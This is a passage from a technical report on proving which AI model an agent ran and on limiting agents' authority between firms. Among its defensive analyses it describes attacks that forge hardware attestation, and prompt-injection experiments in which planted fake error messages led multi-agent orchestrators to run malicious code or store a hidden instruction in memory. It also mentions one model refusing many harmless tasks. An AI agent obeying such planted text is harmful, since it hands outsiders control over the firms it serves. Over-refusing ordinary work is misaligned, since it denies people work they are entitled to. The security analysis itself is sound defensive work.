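Because the check takes the earlier text as given, a genuine continuation of a forged sentence will pass. A validator therefore has to pick a forged segment to discover the forgery. If *f* segments are forged, the chance that at least one validator does so is

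P = 1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose *r* segments from *k*. With two forged segments out of 20, five validators checking one segment each have a 41% chance of success. Ten validators have a 65% chance, or just over 88% if each checks two segments.

Chong and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials for each setting, and the results closely matched the formula. However, the team simulated only the choice of segments and assumed that a validator always recognises a forged segment and never rejects an honest one. The trials therefore did not measure how well the method catches a real substitute model.

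Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds to write 792 tokens on one GPU, and regenerating the last 50 took 2.59 seconds, which is about 12.4 times faster. The check was faster only because it covered 6% of the text, and it was slightly slower per token than the original run. One validator regenerating all 20 segments would find every forgery and do about as much work as ten validators checking two segments each. The benefit of the protocol is that no validator does much work and nobody has to rely on a single validator.

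Exact comparison requires identical hardware and software because computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different GPUs add numbers in different orders. The difference rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then diverge. When Chong and colleagues generated text on an Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada and checked it on an Nvidia A40, honest output failed the check.

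Even on matching hardware, outputs may differ, because the order of addition can also depend on how many other requests the server is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different outputs. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a fix for operators in which the server generates text at normal speed, replays it in batches of a fixed shape so that the additions always happen in the same order, and releases only the tokens that pass this check.

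The alternative is to tolerate small differences. In Token-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the auditor's model reads the finished answer in one pass. At each position, the auditor calculates which token it would have chosen with the same seed and how far below it the provider's token scored. This gap is zero if the tokens match, as over 98% do in honest runs, and usually small if they differ only because rounding decided a near-tie. The auditor then averages the gaps over many tokens. A model can often read a finished answer at three to five times the throughput of writing it, so checking the full text can take less computing time than generating it.

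Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit quantised models from the originals almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of earlier text at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The tests covered three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The shared seed also made cheating harder. When the researchers adjusted the temperature of a quantised model to imitate the original's average statistics, a test without the seed did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked. However, the broker should not choose the seed alone, because it could generate ten answers with ten seeds and send the one it preferred, and that answer would pass the replay.

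Providers can instead send fingerprints, compressed records of the model's internal activations. These revealed 4-bit quantisation after only two tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A broker could write a confirmation by hand, run it through the agreed model and send a perfect fingerprint.

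An auditor can replay a random sample of the answers instead of all of them. Suppose it checks each answer with a probability of 5%, and the broker uses a cheaper model for 60 answers. The chance of checking at least one of the 60 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This is true whether the broker sent 1,000 answers or a million, because only the number of substitutions matters. Sampling at this rate gives little protection against rare cheating, since the chance falls to 23% for five substitutions and 5% for one. If the manufacturer cares about one particular order, the auditor has to replay that order.

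The 95% also assumes that each check is reliable. If the replay recognised only half of the substituted answers it examined, the chance of detection would fall to 1 − 0.975⁶⁰, or 78%. Checks can also produce false alarms. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, 500 checks of honest answers would produce about five false accusations. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to identify a quantised copy, so one short order confirmation may not be enough to detect one.

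An auditor needs the broker's instructions, price list and stock results to replay its answers. The broker would probably show these only to an outside auditor that both firms accept. The broker should also send a hash of the full record with each answer. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the record, so the auditor could tell if the broker rewrote its instructions after learning which answers had been picked.

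### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running on a machine. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD, and some Nvidia GPUs, can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A check might work as follows:

1. The manufacturer sends the broker's machine a fresh random number.
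2. The processor puts this number and a hash of the protected software into a report, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker.
3. The manufacturer checks the signature and the number, and compares the hash with that of the agreed software.
4. The protected software signs its answers with a key that the report identifies, which links the answers to that software.

The hash has to cover the model's weights, the instructions and the monitor. If the software loads its instructions later from an ordinary disk, the report contains no evidence about them. The broker can keep its instructions private if an outside auditor inspects them and tells the manufacturer which hash to expect.

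According to Intel (2026), its attestation service can check a protected virtual machine and Nvidia H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure. These GPUs can run large models without computing a proof for each answer, so attestation is much more practical than zero-knowledge proofs for current models. However, it depends on the hardware's signing keys staying secret.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They used a device, which they built for less than $1,000, that observes the traffic between a processor and its memory. With the key, they could sign reports for software running without any protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running GPU work unprotected.

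*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack, in which a small circuit board drops some writes to memory so that the processor continues with old data as if it were new. The attack forged attestation reports on Intel's system for protected virtual machines. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the board costs under $200 and that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's system. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine.

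The chip makers do not claim that their products protect against these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise keeps the company's earlier position, and SC Media reports that both companies responded to DDRop in the same way. This position is reasonable when a customer rents a server in a guarded data centre and trusts the owner to keep intruders out. It does not help the manufacturer if the broker keeps the server in its own office, because the firm under suspicion then has the physical access the attacks require.

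The broker could instead run its agent in a large cloud company's data centre. The manufacturer would then need evidence of where the machine is, which standard attestation may not include. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, compares the main cloud providers. It finds that reports from Google's protected virtual machines identify genuine hardware and firmware but do not show that the machine is in a Google data centre. Microsoft and Amazon do sign evidence that a machine is in their data centres. The post also describes a planned Intel mechanism that would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor.

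Location does not prevent every attack. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a software attack on AMD servers that lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. It needs no physical access, and AMD has issued firmware updates against it. The connection to the machine can also be vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research in which a client could verify a genuine server and still send encrypted data to a malicious one. None of the seven ways the researchers tested of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this.

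### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The broker would first publish commitments to its model and instructions. A commitment is a short code that binds the broker to specific data without disclosing it. With each answer, the broker would send a proof that the committed model, given the committed instructions and the manufacturer's request, produces that answer. The manufacturer could check the proof without having the model or matching hardware and without trusting a chip maker, though it would have to trust the cryptography. Somebody would still have to confirm that the committed model is the one in the contract.

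Creating the proof takes the broker a lot of computing time, because it has to express the model's whole calculation as algebraic constraints. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Creating the proof took 388.3 seconds, checking it took 2.36 seconds, and the proof was only 183 kB. For the 13-billion-parameter version, Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds of proving for each forward pass, the calculation that produces the next token. They also cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B.

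At 803 seconds per token, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take more than 18 days. It may take less time, since a single pass can process a finished answer, as in replay. But even one pass takes over 13 minutes, and these figures are for small models from 2023.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster protocol. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which took 5.8 milliseconds for the same 7-billion-parameter model, and then reveals only the values along a sampled path through the network. Checking them took 12.44 milliseconds. The proof grew to about 3.4 MB because it includes some of the model's weights. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this protocol leaves most of the calculation unchecked and shows the client a small part of the model.

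### The model, the monitor and the behaviour

Firms could easily confuse three claims about the broker's order: that the agreed model ran with the agreed instructions, that the agreed monitor ran, and that the agent's behaviour was acceptable. The methods support these claims to different degrees.

| Method | The model ran | The monitor ran | The behaviour was acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Evidence about a batch of answers, but little about instructions | No | No |
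| Replay | Yes, for the answers checked | Can recalculate its verdicts, but not show that it controlled the actions | No |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the report covers weights and instructions and the hardware is intact | Yes, under the same conditions | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, but so far only practical for small models | Could prove its verdicts, but not that it controlled the actions | No |

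A proof about the monitor alone should take fairly little computation. The payment rule for order 71, for example, only compares an amount with the highest approval. But a correct verdict has no effect if the broker's agent can make bookings without waiting for it. Attestation can address this if the protected software includes the monitor and is the only program with the password for the carrier's booking system. Even then, the manufacturer has to trust that the broker has not given the password to a second program on another machine.

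The claim about behaviour can be false even if the other two are true. Suppose the broker's stock database wrongly lists a part as coming from an approved maker. The agreed model reads the entry and follows the agreed instructions, the monitor allows the order because the listed maker is approved, and the manufacturer receives a part from an unapproved maker. A replay would start from the same false entry and reproduce the mistake. An attestation report or a zero-knowledge proof would still be valid, because the software did run as agreed.

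The same is true if a sentence in the carrier's reply misleads the agent into accepting a higher price, or if the monitor enforces a badly written rule, as when it allowed two payments on order 71. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that replay can confirm which model, prompt and settings were used but does not prevent the model from hallucinating. Conversely, a broker that secretly used a cheaper model might still have filled the order correctly.

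To judge the behaviour, the manufacturer also needs a sound specification, accurate input data and evidence that this model usually follows such instructions. Proof of execution lets the manufacturer apply that evidence to the order, because it can confirm that the order came from the model and instructions that passed the tests.

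## Establishing identity and limiting delegated authority across organisations

Even with proof that the broker ran the agreed model, the carrier needs to know which agent is calling, whom the agent is acting for and what that party has allowed. Companies' existing access systems suit agents poorly because they were designed for long-lived accounts that belong to people, whereas an agent may run briefly and act for many users at once. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) therefore proposes giving each agent its own short-lived identity, tied to claims that others can verify.

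### One booking request from start to finish

**Discovery.** The broker's agent fetches the carrier's Agent Card from the carrier's website. If the card is signed, the agent checks the signature with the carrier's public key. The check shows whether anyone has altered the card, provided the agent got the key from a source it already trusts, such as the contract between the two firms.

**Authentication.** The two agents then prove who they are. One option is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which gives running programs cryptographic identities. The broker's identity server checks which program is making the request, for example by its container image and service account. SPIFFE's developers also call this check attestation, although it often relies on the operating system or cloud platform rather than on evidence signed by a processor. The server then issues a short-lived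 document containing a public key and a name such as spiffe://broker.example/purchasing-agent.

The agent proves that it holds the matching private key when it opens the connection, so a stolen copy of the document is useless by itself. The carrier can verify the document if it has imported the broker's root keys. The carrier then knows that the broker identifies this program as its purchasing agent, but not who wrote the program or what its instructions are.

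**Delegated authority.** Permission usually comes in an OAuth token. OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets a website read someone's calendar without learning their password. An authorisation server issues the token, and the system that holds the data or provides the service checks it. Between firms, the broker's agent can first get a signed statement from the broker's own server and exchange it at the carrier's server for a token that the carrier's booking system accepts. A draft standard for "identity chaining" describes this exchange. The resulting token might contain:

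| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The carrier's authorisation server |
| Subject | The broker's customer account |
| Actor | The broker's purchasing agent |
| Audience | The carrier's booking system, and no other |
| Permission | One booking, up to €450 |
| Expiry | 17:00 today |

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents carry such tokens across networks and tools, and that operators often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key. The agent signs a fresh proof for every request, so a thief needs the key as well as the token.

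The carrier's booking system checks the signature, audience, expiry and permission, then applies the carrier's own rules, such as the broker's credit limit. Ordinary software should make this access decision, because a persuasive sentence in the request could sway a language model.

**Revocation.** Suppose the broker discovers at 14:00 that someone has taken over its agent. A booking system that checks only the token's signature and expiry will accept the token for another three hours. The booking system could check each token with the carrier's authorisation server, but that server will still report the token as valid until the broker tells the carrier about the takeover. A ten-minute token would reduce the harm from late notice because it would expire within ten minutes, provided someone stopped the server from renewing it.

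### Narrowing authority along a chain

For a smaller order, the manufacturer's purchasing manager lets the buying agent spend up to €10,000 on parts and delivery from three named suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The buying agent passes part of this authority to the broker's agent, which narrows it again before contacting the carrier.

| Grant | Spending | Suppliers | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager to buying agent | Up to €10,000 | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Friday, 18:00 |
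| 2. Buying agent to broker's agent | Up to €4,000 | Alder | Thursday, 18:00 |
| 3. Token for the carrier | One delivery booking, up to €450 | Alder | Wednesday, 17:00 |

The governing rule is that authority may only shrink. If G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the sets of actions that the three grants permit, then

G₃ ⊆ G₂ ⊆ G₁

An action is allowed only if every grant in the chain permits it. At 16:30 on Wednesday, the broker's agent can book a €450 delivery from Alder, but at 17:05 it cannot, even though grant 2 is still valid. It can never book a delivery from Birch, although the manager approved Birch.

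Two kinds of token can enforce this rule. In the first, an authorisation server issues a new token for each step and checks that it is narrower than the last. The carrier sees only the final token and has to trust the server. In the second, each holder adds a signed restriction to the token it received, and the carrier checks the whole chain itself. The carrier depends less on the server, but it may learn that the manufacturer has a €10,000 budget and has promised €4,000 of it to the broker. Both firms might prefer to keep these figures from a supplier.

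OAuth Token Exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, is a standard for the first kind. An agent sends the server a token representing the party it acts for and, optionally, one that identifies the agent. The server returns a new token in which an "act" field names the current actor. If that actor received its authority from another agent, the server can nest the earlier agent inside the field. In the example, the field would name the broker's agent as the current actor, with the manufacturer's buying agent nested inside.

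However, RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors nested in the token as "informational only". The carrier must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Even if the carrier knows that someone has taken over the buying agent and can see that agent's name in the token, a system that follows the standard will not refuse the booking for that reason. The earlier agents also do not sign the nested entries, so a faulty or malicious server could leave one out or invent one. The standard lets each server set its own policy on whether the new token must be narrower than the old one.

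NIST points to two newer specifications that would help. Rich Authorization Requests replace broad permissions such as "make payments" with structured details, such as an amount and a recipient. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry a request's context through a series of calls and progressively narrow authority along the way, but this specification is still in development.

### Budgets and purposes

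The subset rule applies to each grant separately, so it does not limit their total. Suppose the buying agent gives €4,000 of authority to each of three brokers. Each grant is smaller than €10,000, but together the brokers can spend €12,000. The rule that allowed two payments on order 71 had the same kind of flaw.

The manufacturer could subtract each grant from the budget when its agent issues it. The third broker would then get at most €2,000, even if the first two never spent anything. Alternatively, every seller could check a running total with the manufacturer before accepting an order. This would use the budget more efficiently, but orders would fail whenever the manufacturer's server was down. The manufacturer's agent would also have to reserve money before each purchase so that two simultaneous orders couldn't exceed the budget.

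Purpose is harder to express. The manager wants parts to repair production line 3, but grant 2 permits anything from Alder up to €4,000. The buying agent could add the text "for the repair of line 3", and a signature would prevent anyone from changing it, but the carrier still could not tell whether a crate of bearings serves that purpose. A list of permitted part numbers would be easier to check, but the manager would need to know in advance which parts the repair needs.

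In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for help working out how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how an operator can grant an agent the least authority it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

One answer is to ask the manager to approve each purchase. This works for a few expensive orders, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone login requests until the person accepts one. A record of an approval given out of habit is weak evidence that the manager considered the order.

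### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own valid authority for someone who has no right to the result. Norman Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that could write to protected system files. A user who had no permission to change the system's billing file asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

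The broker's agent could make the same mistake. It books deliveries for many customers through a standing account with the carrier. Suppose another customer writes, "Please send the pallet for order 71 to our new address," but order 71 belongs to the manufacturer. If the agent complies, the carrier receives a request from the right agent with a valid token and delivers the manufacturer's parts to the wrong customer. Stricter identity checks would not prevent this, because the agent is genuine.

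The broker can prevent this by replacing the agent's standing authority with only the authority that comes with the customer's request for each task. The other customer's grant would not cover order 71, so the carrier would refuse the change. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST recommends combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions against such attacks. The combination matters because a narrow token for order 71 gives little protection if the agent can also obtain a broader one, or if a language model decides which token applies.

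These measures are less effective when the misleading text arrives as part of a legitimate task. For example, Alder's catalogue might contain a hidden instruction to order its most expensive packaging. If the broker's agent followed it, the purchase would still fall within the manufacturer's grant, which allows both the supplier and the amount. The €4,000 limit would cap the loss but not prevent the purchase.

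### The Salesloft Drift theft

The Salesloft Drift case of August 2025 shows how much access one provider's tokens can give. Drift is a chat agent that hundreds of companies used to question potential buyers. Each company had given Drift an OAuth token for its own Salesforce account, where it stored customer records. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, reports that attackers compromised Drift's connection and gained access to more than 700 organisations.

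Kolhe quotes Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which dates the attacks from 8 August to at least 18 August and attributes the access to compromised OAuth tokens. The attackers could use the tokens directly, so they didn't have to mislead Drift's model. Each customer's system checked the token it received and found it valid. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, did not hear about the theft until 23 August. The data exposed at Cloudflare included support cases and 104 API tokens, which are also credentials.

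Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, and concludes that firms need a way to pass on revocations instantly. His dates support only part of this conclusion. The recorded thefts took place before Drift revoked anything, so a faster signal on 20 August would not have prevented them, but it would have let Cloudflare start replacing the 104 API tokens three days earlier.

Earlier detection or better-protected tokens might have reduced the original theft. DPoP would have made copied tokens useless, unless the attackers had also obtained Drift's private keys or the ability to sign with them. Narrower permissions would have exposed fewer records at each customer. Short-lived tokens would have helped only if the attackers could not renew them.

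In the purchase, the broker is in the same position as Drift. If it keeps a standing token for every customer, one break-in exposes all of them, even if no customer made a mistake.

### InterSAGE

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-layer set of protocols that would add identity and delegation to MCP and A2A without replacing either.

Layer 0 establishes identity by giving each agent an Agent Identity Card, which contains its identifier, its public key and the largest set of permissions it may ever use. A Global Agent Registry signs the card after checking who developed the agent, which code it runs, who operates it and where it is deployed. Someone who steals the operator's login should therefore be unable to register different code under the original developer's name. The agent's private key stays in a protected component called the kernel, which signs on the agent's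 behalf.

*Layer 1, discovery.* In A2A, the broker describes its own agent. In InterSAGE, the provider of each tool signs a credential for the agent that may use it. The carrier, for instance, would sign a credential allowing the broker's agent to call its booking service. The manufacturer could then check that the carrier signed the credential and that it belongs to this agent, fits within the agent's permissions, and is still valid. This is better evidence than the broker's own description, although it does not show that the agent makes good bookings.

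*Layer 2, trust negotiation.* When two agents meet, they verify each other's cards and calculate which permissions apply to the session:

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_A ∩ S_B

S_A and S_B are the two agents' maximum permissions, and S_policy is what the responding agent's own policy allows. Even a badly written policy can never grant more than the cards do. An agent can create a child agent with a subset of its permissions and an expiry no later than its own. Revoking the parent's card also revokes the cards of all its descendants.

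Layer 3 provides accountability. The kernel signs a record of each action, any payments and the agent's use of language models, and links the records so that later changes can be detected.

Layer 2 has two problems when applied to the purchase. First, child agents always belong to the same organisation as their parent, which Zou and colleagues list as a safety feature. The manufacturer's agent therefore cannot create a child card for the broker's agent, and the reduction from €10,000 to €4,000 has to happen in a session instead. Second, the subset rule covers only permissions, so it does not apply to the payment terms a session can carry.

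The intersection is also poorly suited to delegation, because an agent usually hands work to another that can do something it cannot. Suppose the manufacturer's agent may place orders and pay for them, while the broker's agent may search stock and book freight. They have no permissions in common, so the formula permits no actions. The firms would need to define shared permissions, such as "trade parts orders", to make the formula useful.

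Zou and colleagues compare InterSAGE with three other designs in four situations, including a stolen operator credential and an attempt to rewrite old logs. They judge from the designs which guarantees would still hold, but did not run these attacks. They leave formal verification, performance measurements and adversarial testing to later work.

The login exchange in layer 2 shows why that work is necessary. Each agent's kernel generates a random number, signs it and sends both the number and the signature to the other. In a standard challenge and response, each side signs a number chosen by the other, which proves that the signature is new. In InterSAGE's version, an attacker could record a number signed by the broker's agent and present it, with its signature, to a carrier that had never seen it. The two sides then calculate a "shared secret" from the numbers and signatures, but an eavesdropper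 could calculate it too, because all of these were sent over the network. An encrypted connection that already authenticates both ends would prevent both attacks, but the paper's description of the exchange does not include one, even though the paper assumes an attacker who can intercept and replay any message.

The guarantees also depend on a trustworthy kernel. Zou and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls the broker's agent, for example through prompt injection, but not for one who controls the kernel. In the purchase, the broker runs the kernel. InterSAGE therefore offers the manufacturer more protection against a hijacked agent than against a dishonest broker, unless the kernel runs in protected hardware that the broker cannot break into.

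### A design based on central registries

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design based on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. A central root approves registries, the registries register agents, and resolvers help other agents find them. The root needs only a list of approved registries, not a record of every agent.

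To register, the broker proves that it controls its web domain. The registry then adds its own suffix to the domain, so that abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn, and publishes the agent's key, version and abilities. The manufacturer's agent can ask a resolver for agents that sell machine parts, pick one, and choose how thoroughly to verify it. At the basic level, it checks the agent's certificates. At the next level, it also looks for the registration in a public log, and at the highest, it checks that the key matches the agent's domain records.

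Zhang and colleagues built a prototype called ATI and tested registration and discovery on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform. In separate performance tests, registration took 58 milliseconds on average and discovery took 25. The slowest 1% of discovery requests took at least 165 milliseconds. With each component on its own server, the prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations or 29,000 searches per second. These results suggest that looking up an agent need not delay a purchase much. The tests included no attacks, so they do not show how well the design resists false registrations or a compromised registry.

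| | InterSAGE | ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for an agent | A global registry, run as one service or several | A registry approved by the root |
| What the identity covers | Developer, code, operator, deployment and maximum permissions | Domain or other identifier, public key and version |
| Delegation | Shrinking permissions, within one organisation | Not part of the design |
| Revocation | An agent's card and those of its descendants | Individual agents, or a whole registry |
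| Evaluation | Security arguments | Speed of a prototype |

ATI would help the carrier find out whose agent is calling, but the carrier would need another system to learn what the agent may do. InterSAGE addresses both questions, but there is less evidence that it works.

Both designs still need a trusted central party. Zou and colleagues say that a compromise of their global registry would be catastrophic, and they leave agreements between several registries to future work. In ATI, the root can withdraw its approval from a compromised registry, but honest agents registered there would lose their standing too. Firms in different countries would also have to agree on who runs the root. Most of the ATI team works at the China Internet Network Information Center, which administers China's national web domain, and companies elsewhere might not accept a root that the center controls.

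### NIST's identity project

NIST is taking a more gradual approach that builds on standards companies already use. Its February 2026 concept paper proposes a project to demonstrate how OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards could identify agents, limit their access and link their actions to people. The paper drew more than 600 responses. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September NIST outlined a demonstration in software development and operations.

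On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for such systems, which Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, presents with three co-authors. Biometric Update summarises their main requirements:

- Each agent has its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and others can trace it to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
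- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do are separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try.
- The system records the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

Operators should apply the principles according to the risk of each transaction, the environment and the tools the agent can use. So a €450 booking would need less protection than a transfer of the manufacturer's whole parts budget.

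NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. Its August post shows some of the gaps. Companies can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions for a single recipient. But Transaction Tokens are unfinished, and work on linking consumers' agents to their owners' identities is at an early stage. NIST also knows of no standard for when an agent should ask a person for approval.

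The project's scope leaves a larger gap for the three firms. Booth and colleagues started with agents inside companies, where operators have more control and can see more of what happens. They excluded external agents from untrusted sources for now, though they may include public-facing agents later. The October principles cover both consumer and company use, but NIST has not yet published a worked example of them. The planned guide may therefore help the manufacturer control its own buying agent well before it helps the carrier decide whether to accept a booking from the broker's agent.

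### Valid identity and harmful behaviour

The InterSAGE and ATI papers both say that their systems cannot establish whether an agent will behave well. Zhang and colleagues write that a correctly registered agent may still produce unsafe outputs, misuse tools or break an application's rules. They recommend combining ATI with behaviour monitoring and risk scoring. Zou and colleagues exclude cases in which prompt injection makes an agent misuse permissions it legitimately has.

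The broker's agent could therefore pass every check in this process and still order the wrong parts from Alder. The records would help the manufacturer find out which agent placed the order and under whose authority, but only after the broker had committed the money.

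## Keeping instructions and confidential data within permitted limits

A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so an agent may obey a sentence that its operator never wrote. Training makes the model more likely to obey the operator than a web page but doesn't guarantee it, and authentication doesn't help when an honest agent passes the sentence on. Confidential data causes a similar problem, because once the broker's model has read the broker's profit margin, anything the model writes afterwards might reveal it.

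### How outside text reaches a privileged tool

Suppose the manufacturer also runs a payment agent that can change suppliers' stored bank details. In an online parts catalogue, an attacker hides an instruction to change the broker's account number.

1. The broker's agent reads the catalogue to answer a question about a part.
2. It includes the passage in its reply to the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer's buying agent treats the reply as information about the order and forwards it to the payment agent.
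4. The payment agent receives the text from an agent whose requests it normally carries out, and changes the account number.

All three agents are honest, and every message comes from an authenticated sender. Yet the planted sentence has gained authority, because it began as text on a stranger's website and is now part of a request from the manufacturer's own buying agent. Yang and colleagues describe the same path in their review, in which outside content enters a system and trusted agents relay it to an agent with a privileged tool. Each step can look valid to someone who checks only that step.

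### Experiments on control-flow hijacking

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that decides which other agent acts next based on the other agents' reports, including their error messages. An attacker who can influence those reports can change the control flow, the order in which agents and tools run.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested attacks that used web pages and files imitating error messages. An honest agent read the content and reported the false error. The orchestrator then tried to fix the error by sending a file to an agent that could run code, and running the file gave an outsider control of the computer.

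The tests covered three open-source frameworks, and AutoGen had three different methods for choosing the next agent. These are the success rates for an attack that began with a web page:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
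| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | no result | no result |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report average attack success rates of 45% to 64% per system. The simple means of the rows are somewhat higher, at 49% to 77%, and both ranges are alarming. Older prompt-injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time in the systems where the team tested them.

The models' refusals gave little protection. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but the attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs with that model. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some instead and a third agent ran it.

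Those models date from 2024. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on MultiAgentDojo, a version of the AgentDojo benchmark that divides each set of tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. Without an added defence, planted instructions succeeded in 36.1% of 949 attempts against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5. The attacks differ from those Triedman and colleagues used, so comparing the two sets of figures does not measure progress over time.

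The low rates also do not show that the newest models are safe. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised the benchmark, and the same caution may have helped it resist the attacks. MultiAgentDojo's attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new wording. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model in the study.

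A hijacked agent can also save an instruction for later. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a backup file presented deleting another file as routine cleaning. One agent read the backup without acting on it. The orchestrator then passed the contents to a second agent, which copied the instruction into the system's long-term memory and deleted the file. The instruction was still in memory at the end of the next session. This single run doesn't show how often such failures happen.

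### Information-flow labels

In information-flow control, the software around the model labels each piece of data with its source or who may receive it, and carries the label over to anything the agent produces from that data. This does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a confidentiality label that lists the permitted readers and an integrity label that marks the data as trusted or untrusted.

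An output receives the most restrictive combination of its inputs' labels. If *z* combines *x* and *y*, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and *z* is untrusted if either input is. Before the software sends data to a set of recipients *R*, it checks that R ⊆ readers(z), so that every recipient is a permitted reader.

The broker's agent might apply these rules to the order for 500 parts as follows:

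| Data | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's price for the parts, €9,200 | Manufacturer, broker | Trusted |
| Carrier's freight quote, €450 | Broker, carrier | Untrusted |
| Total, €9,650 | Broker | Untrusted |

The software blocks the order confirmation because the manufacturer isn't permitted to see the total. The block protects the confidential freight quote, which the manufacturer could work out if it knew the total and the price of the parts. But the broker can't sell anything if its customers can't see the total, so it has to make an exception that lets the manufacturer see this one, a step called declassification. The model shouldn't make such exceptions itself, because a planted instruction could cause it to release something else.

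The integrity label causes a similar problem. A second rule allows a consequential action, such as a booking or a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. The broker's model has to read the carrier's reply to decide whether €450 is acceptable. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its output, so the software must treat everything the model writes from then on as untrusted. The agent then cannot book the delivery or take any other consequential action for the rest of the task.

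Costa and colleagues measured this effect by adding labels and rules to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. The agent's completion rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%, even though these runs contained no attacks.

Even with labels, an observer can also learn something confidential from which actions an agent takes. If the broker's agent requests a delivery from its second warehouse only when the first is empty, the carrier learns about the broker's stock without receiving any stock figures. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost all visible actions after an agent has read confidential data.

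### How CaMeL and FIDES separate planning from reading

CaMeL and FIDES try to keep an agent useful by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses its actions. They build on the "dual LLM" pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and can request tools, while a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

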